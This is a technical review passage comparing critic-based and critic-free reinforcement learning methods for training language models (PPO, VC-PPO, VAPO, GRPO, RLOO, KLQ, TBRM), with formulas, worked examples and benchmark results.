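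Practitioners often started the critic as a copy of the reward model, since both output a single number. But a reward model is trained to score finished responses, and it tended to give lower scores to responses that were cut off earlier. The critic's predictions therefore rose as the response went on, which gave token after token a positive temporal-difference error. GAE adds up the errors from each token onward, so the earliest tokens got the most undeserved credit. Yuan and colleagues argue that this favoured short responses.

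The other habit was setting λ to 0.95. The final reward then has a weight of only 0.6% at 100 tokens from the end, so the critic learns almost entirely from its own earlier predictions. The weight is about 8% at 50 tokens from the end, which may help explain why the same setting had caused less trouble on short responses.

The proposed fix, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on responses from the frozen starting policy, with the final reward as the target at every token. It then keeps λ at 1 for the critic's targets but uses a lower value for the policy's advantages. With the context limited to about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on recent problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 5.6% for PPO and 41.9% for VC-PPO. The VC-PPO run used λ = 0.99 for the policy. A value of 0.95 gave 41.3% and a value of 1 gave 29.4%, so some bootstrapping was useful once the critic had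 good targets. Accuracy at the same point in later training was 20.6% with 50 critic pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150, so more pretraining was not always better.

Yuan and colleagues also offer a proof that training the critic with a different λ from the actor's adds no bias to the policy gradient. The proof covers only the critic's role as a baseline. The critic's predictions also appear in the bootstrapped returns, where their errors can still bias the gradient, so the case for separate values of λ depends on the experiments.

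VAPO adds a λ that depends on the response's length, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(α·l)

With α = 0.05, λ is 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The advantage then draws mostly on temporal-difference errors within the next 5% or so of the response, however long it is. Yue and colleagues tested the recipe on a model of the same size, again with a verifiable reward, and removed one component at a time:

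| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without separate λ for policy and critic | 33% |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45% |
| Full VAPO | 60% |

Removing any one of four other changes, including a looser clipping limit for increases in probability, lowers the score by 5 to 14 points. These losses can't be added together, because each was measured with the rest of the system in place.

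At α = 0.05, the formula carries almost none of the final reward back to the first token. Wei and colleagues show that the weight on the fully observed return at that token is about e^(−1/α), or roughly two billionths. Early credit in VAPO therefore depends almost entirely on the critic, which fits with how badly the method did without critic pretraining. Raising α to 0.5 increases the weight to 14%.

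The useful range of λ may be so narrow that tests comparing only 0.95 with 1 would miss it. On reasoning puzzles with responses of up to 8,192 tokens, Venkatraman and colleagues got clearly higher rewards with λ = 0.999888 than with λ = 1. At 0.999888, the first token of an 8,192-token response still receives about 40% of the final signal.

### Other sources of instability

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested PPO for faults by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should have reached nearly full reward, but ordinary PPO collapsed. Replacing its clipping rule with a limit on each token's change in probability stabilised training at λ = 1, but not at λ = 0.99.

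One remaining problem was that the critic could predict impossible values. The reward was 0 or 1, but an ordinary output layer can produce any number, so the critic's output was squeezed into that range. Another problem was the critic's target. With λ = 0.99, the target contains the critic's own old predictions, and the critic soon matched it almost perfectly while policy training remained unstable. Switching the target to the final reward helped, as in VC-PPO.

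They also stopped dividing the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. As a policy nears its best, its advantages should shrink towards zero, leaving mostly noise, which the division scales back up. GRPO's division has a similar effect within each group.

Qi and colleagues also improved on a strong critic-based baseline by bounding the critic's output and leaving the advantages undivided when they trained on about 40,000 problems, and again with two 30-billion-parameter models. All of these runs used verifiable rewards. Bounding the critic is harder in preference training because a reward model's scores have no fixed range. Developers would first have to cap or rescale the scores, and account for the KL penalties.

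### Critics that miss changes within a response

A drawback of using the final reward as the critic's target is that every token in a response gets the same target. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that critics trained this way can distinguish good responses from bad ones but largely fail to detect where a response goes right or wrong, a problem they call value flattening.

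One experiment compared a critic's predictions with close estimates of the true V. It used 64 responses to mathematics problems, each cut off at 19 different points. From each point, the policy generated between 128 and 256 continuations, and the share that ended correctly served as the estimate. These estimates often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Credit for each part of a response depends on these changes, so a critic that misses them loses much of its advantage over a single score for the whole response.

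The paper identifies two causes. For a response with final reward R, predictions v₁ to v_T and average prediction v̄, the critic's loss splits exactly into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation in the critic's predictions within the response. Given enough different continuations of the same partial text, the true V would still minimise the total loss. But in training, the critic sees most long partial texts only once, so little in the data discourages flat predictions. The other cause of flatness is that neighbouring texts differ by a single token and produce nearly identical updates, which pull their predictions together.

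Li and colleagues propose training the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, with a fourth at 95% for long responses. The critic still predicts at every token. Training it this way cut its squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. With a verifiable reward, average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

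The positions of the points matter as well as their number. Three points at random positions gave 36.6% accuracy on the smaller model, slightly worse than training on every token. Leaving out the extra point near the end, at 95%, lowered accuracy to 44.1% and made the model's responses far more repetitive.

### Critics that write out their reasoning

An ordinary critic reads a partial response and outputs a number in one pass through the network. Shan and colleagues suspect that one pass is too little computation to estimate some values, because judging a half-finished proof can require working through it. They cite results from complexity theory showing that there are probably value functions that no network of fixed depth can compute. Those results concern specially constructed problems, so they make the suspicion plausible but don't prove it for ordinary text.

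They tested this more directly by training ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the value of one fixed policy, repeating each size ten times. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied widely between repeats. Critics that wrote out their reasoning first had lower errors at every size and improved with size.

The generative critic reads the problem and partial solution, reasons in words, and rates the chance of success from 0 to 10 in whole numbers. It learns the format from examples written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning on a reward of 1 minus its squared prediction error. It scores segments of a response because reasoning about every token would be far too slow. Given eight possible next segments, it picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for random choice.

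The policy improved less. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with verifiable rewards averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests with the generative critic and 50.4% with VC-PPO, which uses an ordinary critic. Two of the tests account for nearly all of that gap. Each training iteration with the generative critic took about 2.1 times the computation of standard PPO.

### Critics with information hidden from the policy

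Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. A privileged critic might receive the correct answer, or other responses to the same prompt along with their rewards. Using the critic's estimate as a baseline still adds no bias to the policy gradient, provided the information doesn't depend on the token under evaluation. The critic therefore can't use the tokens that come after it in the same response.

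In *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the policy is trained with a verifiable reward and writes eight responses to each mathematics problem. When the critic evaluates one response, it also receives one correct and one incorrect response from the other seven. If those seven are all correct or all incorrect, it receives two of them, and if they are all incorrect, it also receives the correct answer. Average accuracy on five tests was 50.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 43.5% under ordinary PPO, and 51.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 47.9%.

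Seeing other responses and the correct answer saves an imperfect critic some work, such as solving the problem itself or estimating how often this policy succeeds at it. Liang and colleagues instead explain the gain as extra information that reduces uncertainty about the outcome, which can't be quite right for a fixed policy. The policy writes its responses independently, so once the prompt and partial text are known, a perfect critic would learn nothing more from the other responses about how this one will end. The correct answer wouldn't change a perfect critic's prediction either, because the prompt already determines that answer.

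Results from Venkatraman and colleagues fit that explanation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several kinds of puzzle, all with verifiable rewards, and the privileged critic beat the ordinary one on every task. The gain was largest in sudoku, where the critic received the solved grid and no longer had to compute whether a half-filled grid could be completed. Their separate method, TETHER, mixes an ordinary critic's prediction with the average reward of the other responses. It starts with the average alone and gives the critic more weight as the critic's predictions improve. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks they tried.

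Giving the critic hidden information can also speed up overfitting. In the small test by Qi and colleagues, access to the answers made training faster, but accuracy on new problems peaked earlier and then declined. With the larger set of 40,000 problems, the answers improved accuracy on new problems too.

The same paper includes the experiment closest to preference training. A language model judged open-ended responses against a written rubric for each prompt, so the reward was neither an automatic check nor a model of human comparisons. Giving the critic the rubric made its value estimates more accurate but did not improve the policy, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

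Preference training rarely provides a correct answer to give the critic, but it can provide other responses and their reward-model scores. These could be especially useful in preference training because the critic could use the scores to infer the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores instead of learning it.

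## When is a critic worth its cost?

Early RLHF on language models mostly used PPO, which includes a critic. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues pointed out that PPO can need four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic), and tested whether preference training would suffer without the critic. Training without one worked better, and their results helped critic-free methods gain acceptance.

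### PPO against simpler methods

The experiments used two public collections of human preferences. In one, the model summarises Reddit posts, and in the other it replies to a user as a helpful and harmless assistant. The policies were Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, on both tasks, and Llama, with 7 billion, on dialogue only. For a given task and model, every method in the table below trained against the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared the results with reference summaries or with the replies that people had preferred, which gave these win rates:

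| Method | Use of a critic | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Baseline and bootstrapping | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Baseline only | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | None | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | None | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

RLOO scores highest, but it generates several responses per prompt at each step, so REINFORCE is the fairer comparison with PPO. REINFORCE beats PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points. Most of that gap already appears between PPO and vanilla policy gradient (second row), which is PPO with λ set to 1 and no clipping. Vanilla policy gradient still uses the critic as a baseline but never bootstraps from it. Removing clipping alone changed little, so bootstrapping is the more likely cause of the gap. In a separate test with λ at 0,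 0.5, 0.95 and 1, the reward rose each time λ increased.

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to how concentrated a fine-tuned model's token probabilities are. After the first token of a reply, their Llama model put about 60% of its probability on a single token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, so a critic had little noise to remove.

The results are stronger evidence against this particular critic than against critics in general. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote replies of only 16.5 tokens on average, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO. Yuan and colleagues later traced a similar shortening to a badly initialised critic combined with bootstrapping, and the 2024 runs predate their fixes. The learned baseline also did slightly worse than a moving average on all three tests, even though it can adapt to the prompt, so its predictions were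 probably poor.

### The same contest at many batch sizes

Later papers reported that repaired critics beat GRPO, but they usually tested one batch size on a narrow set of tasks. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. GRPO and PPO maximised the same objective, which multiplies each token's advantage by its importance ratio and ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside the range from 0.5 to 5. They differed in how they computed the advantages and in how they sampled responses. GRPO drew up to 16 responses per prompt, while PPO used more prompts and drew one response for each.

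There were three kinds of task, all with a single reward at the end:

- Control: a small network swings up a pendulum or makes a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, move forward, in episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions.
- Mathematics: a 3-billion-parameter model answers problems in up to 4,096 tokens.
- Terminal work: a 4-billion-parameter model carries out computer tasks by typing commands, over as many as 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

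PPO used VAPO's length-adaptive λ with three values of α. At the first step of a long response, the fully observed return has almost no weight with α = 0.1 (heavy bootstrapping), 14% with α = 0.5 (moderate) and 51% with α = 1.5 (light). The next table gives the batch size, in complete responses or episodes, from which GRPO stayed ahead or tied. Wei and colleagues counted a lead only if it exceeded twice the standard error.

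| Task | Heavy bootstrapping | Moderate | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
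| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO leads throughout the largest sizes |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO still leads at 65,536 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal work | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

PPO usually outperformed GRPO at small batch sizes, and GRPO needed larger batches to catch up when episodes were longer or the task was more complex. HalfCheetah was an exception when PPO used heavy bootstrapping. There, GRPO matched PPO in 200-action episodes at a smaller batch size than it needed to overtake PPO in 25-action episodes, though it never overtook PPO in the longer ones. PPO stayed competitive over the widest range of batch sizes with light bootstrapping. In the control tasks, PPO scored almost exactly the same with light bootstrapping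 as it did when the critic served only as a baseline (λ = 1).

The language-model results show how much was at stake. These are average test scores, in per cent, on five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks:

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
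| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The best critic raised mathematics scores by 2.7 points with four responses per batch, but gave no gain by 1,024. In terminal work, it raised scores by as much as 5.9 points, at a batch size of 512. The untrained models scored 20.0% and 18.0%, so both methods improved them greatly. The gaps in the terminal results are less certain than those in mathematics because they come from one training run per setting, and their standard errors reflect only repeated evaluation.

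PPO's critics had access to information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer. This made little difference in mathematics, where removing the information changed the average test score by at most 0.3 points with light bootstrapping.

### Larger batches remove noise but not bias

Each batch gives an estimate of the policy gradient, the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. A larger batch reduces the noise in this estimate but not the bias from bootstrapping, which can make the average estimate point in the wrong direction.

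Wei and colleagues look only at the gradient's direction, because common optimisers largely ignore its length. They measure error by the cosine of the angle between the batch's gradient and the true one, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

The alignment c is the cosine between the method's average gradient and the true gradient. The noise scale ν is the variance of the gradient from a single response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When the batch size B equals ν, noise reduces the cosine between the batch's gradient and the true gradient to 71% of c. As B grows further, this cosine approaches c.

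Suppose, with invented numbers, that GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, while heavily bootstrapped PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000. With 100 responses, PPO's expected cosine is 0.27 and GRPO's is 0.16. With 100,000 responses, PPO has 0.90 and GRPO has 0.98. Setting the two formulas equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes:

B* = (c_PPO² · ν_GRPO − c_GRPO² · ν_PPO) / (c_GRPO² − c_PPO²)

In this example, B* is about 11,800. If lighter bootstrapping raised PPO's alignment to 0.99 and its noise scale to 2,000, B* would rise to about 96,500. At that batch size both cosines would be close to 0.98, so the two methods would look about equal in training.

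The formula predicted the cosine accurately in the control tasks, where Wei and colleagues could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. They measured c and ν at a batch size of 65,536 and predicted the cosine at smaller sizes with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200 in HalfCheetah, and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum, which fits the later crossovers.

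At every HalfCheetah checkpoint compared, PPO's average gradient was further from the true direction than GRPO's. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons, so in about a quarter of them the critic did not reduce the noise scale, which is the benefit that is supposed to justify it. The same measurements were not made on the study's language models, whose training also used slightly outdated samples and an optimiser that departs from the plain gradient. The explanation is therefore less secure for the language models, although their scores follow the same pattern.

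### Memory and GPU time

A critic is typically as large as the policy, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). It also takes more memory than the reference policy or the reward model, because training it requires gradients and optimiser data as well as weights. With the Adam optimiser and mixed-precision arithmetic, a model in training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, and a frozen one takes 2. A separate policy, critic, reference policy and reward model, each with 7 billion parameters, would need about 252 gigabytes, including 112 for the critic but excluding memory for the text itself. A critic that shares the policy's network avoids most of those 112 gigabytes.

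A critic reduces total computing time if it saves more time on sampling than its training takes. In terminal tasks, generating responses took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time. Wei and colleagues estimate that moderate PPO needed 91 GPU-hours with batches of 128 to match what GRPO achieved in 342 GPU-hours with batches of 512. Those figures exclude the critic's initial training, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was shared by all the PPO runs. Adding all 50 hours to this one run would bring PPO's total to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's.

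At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO reached the highest average of all with a batch size of 1,024, and used less computation than any run with a batch size of 4,096. A critic therefore adds little for a developer who can use large batches. The estimates exclude the computation needed to run the sandboxes in which the models typed their commands. This rises with batch size, so including it would favour small batches, and therefore PPO, a little more.

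### Short replies

None of these language-model runs used a reward model or a KL penalty, so the crossover batch sizes don't transfer directly to RLHF. The same reasoning still favours dropping the critic for ordinary chat. Chat replies are short, which tends to keep the noise scale low, and each gets a single score at the end. Sampling a few more replies takes little compute, and their scores provide a baseline without a learned critic's error.

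The 2024 experiments are consistent with this. Ahmadian and colleagues generated 512 responses per batch for Pythia and 2,048 for Llama, around the sizes at which GRPO had caught up in mathematics. PPO trailed by the most in the Llama runs, though the change of model could also explain that.

Few comparisons from 2025 and 2026 seem to use a reward model to test a critic against a good critic-free method. *REINFORCE++* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a Bradley-Terry reward model, but compared only critic-free methods. Its method, which normalises advantages across the whole batch, scored 46.7 with one response per prompt, while GRPO scored 46.8 with four. If that result holds more widely, chat training may need neither a critic nor several responses per prompt.

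*Debate as Reward* (2026) compared PPO with GRPO for training a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas, using rewards from a system of debating models. GRPO scored higher on novelty (4.14 against 3.56) and effectiveness (4.46 against 4.24), while PPO scored higher on feasibility (4.09 against 3.82). PPO's ideas were less novel than those of the untrained model, which scored 3.77. The comparison is small, covers only one dataset, and has no overall winner.

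### Long conversations

A critic is easier to justify when conversations last many turns. Each sample then takes more compute, especially if another model has to simulate the user, and the chance of success can change sharply during the conversation. By the tenth turn of a negotiation, one conversation may be close to agreement and another close to collapse. A critic can estimate a different value for each because it takes the conversation so far as input, whereas an average over the whole group assigns both the same value.

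The two-token example shows the same effect on a small scale. Under the uniform policy, V is 1 at every point before the last token, so the average reward is a perfect baseline. Under the optimal policy, V is 1.76 after a and 1 after b, while the average reward is 1.46, so a critic could provide a better baseline for the second token.

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) shows that, in conversations, a critic used as a baseline reduces noise only if its prediction errors are smaller than the errors from using the group's average in place of V. It also shows that more turns need not widen PPO's relative advantage. Noise grows with the number of turns under both PPO and the group-average method, and the ratio of the two noise levels depends on how much V varies from one conversation to another.

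One experiment used PPO and GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on social tasks, such as negotiating or asking a favour, in conversations of 10 to 20 turns. A language model scored every turn against criteria written for that point in the conversation, and the final turn also earned a reward for success. With GPT-5.5 as the other speaker, the PPO-trained model achieved its goal 63.3% of the time. The GRPO-trained model achieved its goal 53.4% of the time, barely above the untrained model's 52.5%.

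PPO's batches held about 1,060 conversations, so scarce samples alone don't explain its better results. It also relied fairly little on bootstrapping. The critic predicted values once per turn instead of once per token, and with λ = 0.95, the fully observed return has a weight at the first turn of 63% in a 10-turn conversation and 38% in a 20-turn one.

GRPO, however, had an unusually weak baseline because it used one average reward for all turns, although the last turn carried the large bonus for success. A separate average for each turn would have removed some of the resulting noise without a critic. The critic also depended on turn-by-turn scores, which standard RLHF data do not contain. When Wang, Wang and colleagues trained on the final outcome alone, the success rate fell to 53.2%.

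A second multi-turn comparison gave mixed results. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to comfort a simulated user over at most ten turns. A language model played the user and kept an emotion score from 0 to 100, whose final value served as the reward. The authors call this reward verifiable, but it is a model's judgement and so closer to a reward model than to checking an answer. The average final scores were:

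| Training | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model reasons in writing before each reply | 79.2 | 72.0 |
| Model replies directly | 61.7 | 68.3 |

The untrained model scored 13.3, so here GRPO learned a great deal from the same kind of long conversation. On everyday chat outside the training topics, PPO scored higher both with written reasoning (62.1 against 53.0) and without it (53.4 against 49.2). But on a random sample of 30 test conversations that the researchers tracked during training, GRPO with written reasoning reached 83.8 and PPO 79.7, reversing the order in the main test. Because the ranking changed with the sample, a gap of seven points is weak evidence for keeping a critic.

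## How can a language model be trained by learning action values?

Value-based methods estimate how well the best policy would perform, whereas PPO's critic estimates how well the current policy performs. Researchers have long used value-based methods in games and control, but few have applied them to language models.

### Q-learning and the Bellman equation

Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward from adding token a to the partial response s and choosing every later token as well as possible. If s′ is the text after adding a, these values obey the Bellman equation:

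Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)

At the last token, Q* is simply the response's score. Q-learning starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them after every observed token, using a learning rate α between 0 and 1:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r(s, a) + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is a temporal-difference error like the critic's, except that it uses the value of the best next token, regardless of which token the current policy would choose. The data can therefore come from any policy that samples the relevant tokens often enough.

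*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, illustrates the difference with a grid puzzle in which the shortest path runs along a cliff. Q-learning learns the cliff path because its value estimates assume no missteps. SARSA, which estimates the value of the current policy including its random exploratory steps, learns a longer, safer route. In the two-token example, starting with *a* corresponds to taking the cliff path. Q-learning assigns a value of 2 to *a* and 1 to *b*, so it picks *a* and then always *c*.

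### The version with a KL penalty

Always writing ac is a poor policy once the KL penalty counts. Including that penalty replaces the maximum with a softer function:

V*(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q*(s, a) / β), summed over all tokens a

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s′)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β)

V* is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, so tokens with high values dominate it. As β approaches zero, V* approaches the highest Q* among the tokens the reference policy can produce. When β is very large, V* is close to the plain average of Q* under the reference policy. Here, both V* and Q* include future KL penalties as well as reward.

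The example is easiest to solve from the end. The last tokens have Q* values of 2 and 0 after a, and 1 and 1 after b. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy:

- V* after a is log(0.5 · e² + 0.5 · e⁰) = 1.434
- V* after b is log(0.5 · e¹ + 0.5 · e¹) = 1
- V* at the start is log(0.5 · e^1.434 + 0.5 · e¹) = 1.240
- the best probability of a is 0.5 · e^(1.434 − 1.240) = 0.607
- the best probability of c after a is 0.5 · e^(2 − 1.434) = 0.881

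Multiplying the last two gives 0.534 for ac, which matches the whole-response formula, and V* at the start equals β log Z. After a, the optimal policy's reward is 1.76, and subtracting a penalty of 0.33 for favouring c so strongly leaves 1.43.

Q* is 1.434 for action a and 1 for the alternative, while a critic for the uniform policy gives both the same value. A learner estimating Q* still has to find out what a leads to, but it doesn't have to wait for the policy to change.

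*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a converse. If β log(π/π_ref) equals the policy's own advantage for every token, with future penalties included, then the policy is optimal. The uniform policy fails this test because its log-ratios are all zero, while c and d have advantages of +1 and −1 after a. Several recent methods train the policy by reducing mismatches like this one.

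### Why few developers use it

A language model already outputs a number for every token in its vocabulary, and finding the largest takes almost no time. The common objection that the vocabulary is too large is therefore overstated, as when *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it intractable to find the maximum of Q over 128,000 tokens at every position. Learning accurate values for tokens that were never tried in the training data is much harder. Taking the maximum tends to select tokens whose values are overestimated, and bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier tokens.

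The KL penalty only partly protects against overestimated action values. A token with a reference probability of one in a million hardly affects V* if its value is similar to the other tokens' values. But at β = 0.05, overestimating its value by 0.7 is enough to make it contribute as much to V* as all the other tokens combined.

The single reward at the end is another obstacle. If Q-learning updates a 300-token response from first token to last, each pass carries the reward back by one token, so the first token's value doesn't change until the 300th pass. Value estimates can also diverge when a method combines bootstrapping, a neural network's approximations and data from another policy, which the survey describes as the "deadly triad".

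Generalising across states is difficult because each state is the entire text so far. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained small Q-learning networks to find a sequence of ten correct choices between two actions, where any mistake meant starting again. A network that saw its current position learned the sequence within 30,000 steps, while one that saw only its past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000. A pretrained language model can recognise similar texts far better than a small network trained from scratch, so it should have less difficulty generalising.

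Finally, there is no pretrained Q-function to start from. A fine-tuned language model is a good initial policy, but a new value network has not learned which tokens lead to high rewards. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that it was "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to devise general, scalable ways to get reliable value models. That remark concerns the kind of critic used in PPO, but there is little reason to expect the best policy's values to be easier to learn.

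Developers also have a cheap substitute in group baselines, which the survey gives as one reason why critic-free policy gradients became the default.

### Building Q from the policy

KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), from Brown and colleagues, gets around the missing Q-function by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy:

Q(s, a) = β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) + V(s)

The language model provides π, and an extra output layer provides V. Training starts with π equal to π_ref, the fine-tuned model, so the logarithm is zero and Q is the same for every token. KLQ has no separate policy objective, because changing Q changes the policy too.

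KLQ collects and scores responses as PPO does. Its temporal-difference error for each token is

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward model's score at the last token and zero elsewhere. It leaves out the KL penalty because Q already contains it. Substituting the definition of Q gives exactly PPO's error. KLQ sums later errors with the same shrinking weights, set by λ, and adds the total to the old Q to form a target. Training then reduces the squared difference between Q and that target.

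Suppose the policy in the example is uniform and V is 1 at every point before the end. The targets after a are 2 for c and 0 for d. Fitting them exactly would raise the probability of c after a to 0.881 and V after a to 1.434. The average target for a is still 1 in this round, so its probability stays at one half. In the next round, its target is 1.434 and its probability rises to 0.607. Two rounds of exact fitting reach the optimum, although real training takes many small steps.

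Brown and colleagues prove that if KLQ minimises its loss completely in each round, it produces the same sequence of policies and values as a modified PPO. This PPO replaces clipping with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The penalty's weight is β(1 − α)/α, where α is the fraction of the way each target moves from the old Q towards the new estimate. The experiments set α to 1, which makes the weight zero. The matching PPO would then have nothing to hold it near its previous policy, so in practice KLQ relied on limiting the number of gradient steps per batch. Because the proof assumes complete minimisation, it doesn't imply that real runs of KLQ and PPO will coincide.

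The tests used one-billion-parameter Pythia models, reward models trained on human preferences, and the same kinds of summarisation and dialogue tasks that Ahmadian and colleagues used. The settings were defaults already tuned for PPO. KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards and took almost the same time, though KLQ sometimes lagged slightly on dialogue. They also had a similar trade-off between reward and distance from the reference policy.

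GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses on both tasks at every strength of KL penalty tested, but the margins of error were wide because each task had only 32 prompts. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ handles the penalty in a more principled way, though the shared error formula is some reason to doubt this. There is stronger evidence that a value-based method can match PPO on ordinary preference training without extra computation.

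KLQ did best with λ near 0.95, whereas PPO did better with λ = 1 in the 2024 experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues. Some bootstrapping may be more useful when the values also define the policy, but the runs were too noisy to be sure.

### One squared error per response

Trajectory Bellman residual minimisation (TBRM) needs no extra output layer. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, start from how a language model turns its raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities:

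log π(a|s) = logit(s, a) − log Σ exp(logit(s, a′)), summed over all tokens a′

This has the same form as the optimal policy's formula, so the logit can serve as Q and the logarithm of the sum as V if rewards are divided by β and each token's reference log-probability is then added to its reward. Adding a constant to every logit at one position changes V without changing any probability, so the logits can store a value that the policy alone doesn't determine.

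The Bellman equation should hold at every token. TBRM adds up the amounts by which it fails along a response and squares the total. Each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave

loss = (V(x) + log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y) / β)²

The loss is zero for every response when π is the optimal policy and V(x) is log Z(x). In the example, the uniform policy with V(x) = 1 has errors of −1 for ac, +1 for ad and 0 for the other two. At the optimum, the error for ac is 1.240 + 0.760 − 2 = 0, and the other three errors are also zero.

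Training has to update V and the policy together. Yuan, Chen and colleagues test an iterative version that freezes V at its previous value while fitting the policy. They construct a case with two possible responses in which this version stays at the uniform policy forever. Their learner could choose only between the uniform and the optimal Q-function, so the case proves that freezing V can fail but doesn't show how often it would.

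They trained two models on about 17,400 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

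TBRM leads by about one point in each matched comparison, a gap small enough that another random seed might change it. Its savings in memory and time are clearer. With the larger model and one response per prompt, TBRM used 33% less GPU memory and 22.5% less time than PPO, mainly because it has no critic. It also ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four responses per prompt, but its accuracy was 1.3 points lower. When both used four responses, TBRM and GRPO needed about the same resources.

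These runs sampled fresh responses from the current policy at every step and made one update per batch. Under those conditions, differentiating the loss through log π gives the REINFORCE gradient, with the KL penalty in the reward and V(x) as the baseline. The same error also trains V. Brown and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Schulman, Chen and Abbeel with the general result that this kind of Q-learning mixes policy-gradient and value-fitting steps when every gradient step uses fresh samples. Do and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for their own squared loss. The table therefore compares different forms of policy gradient at least as much as it compares learning values with learning policies.

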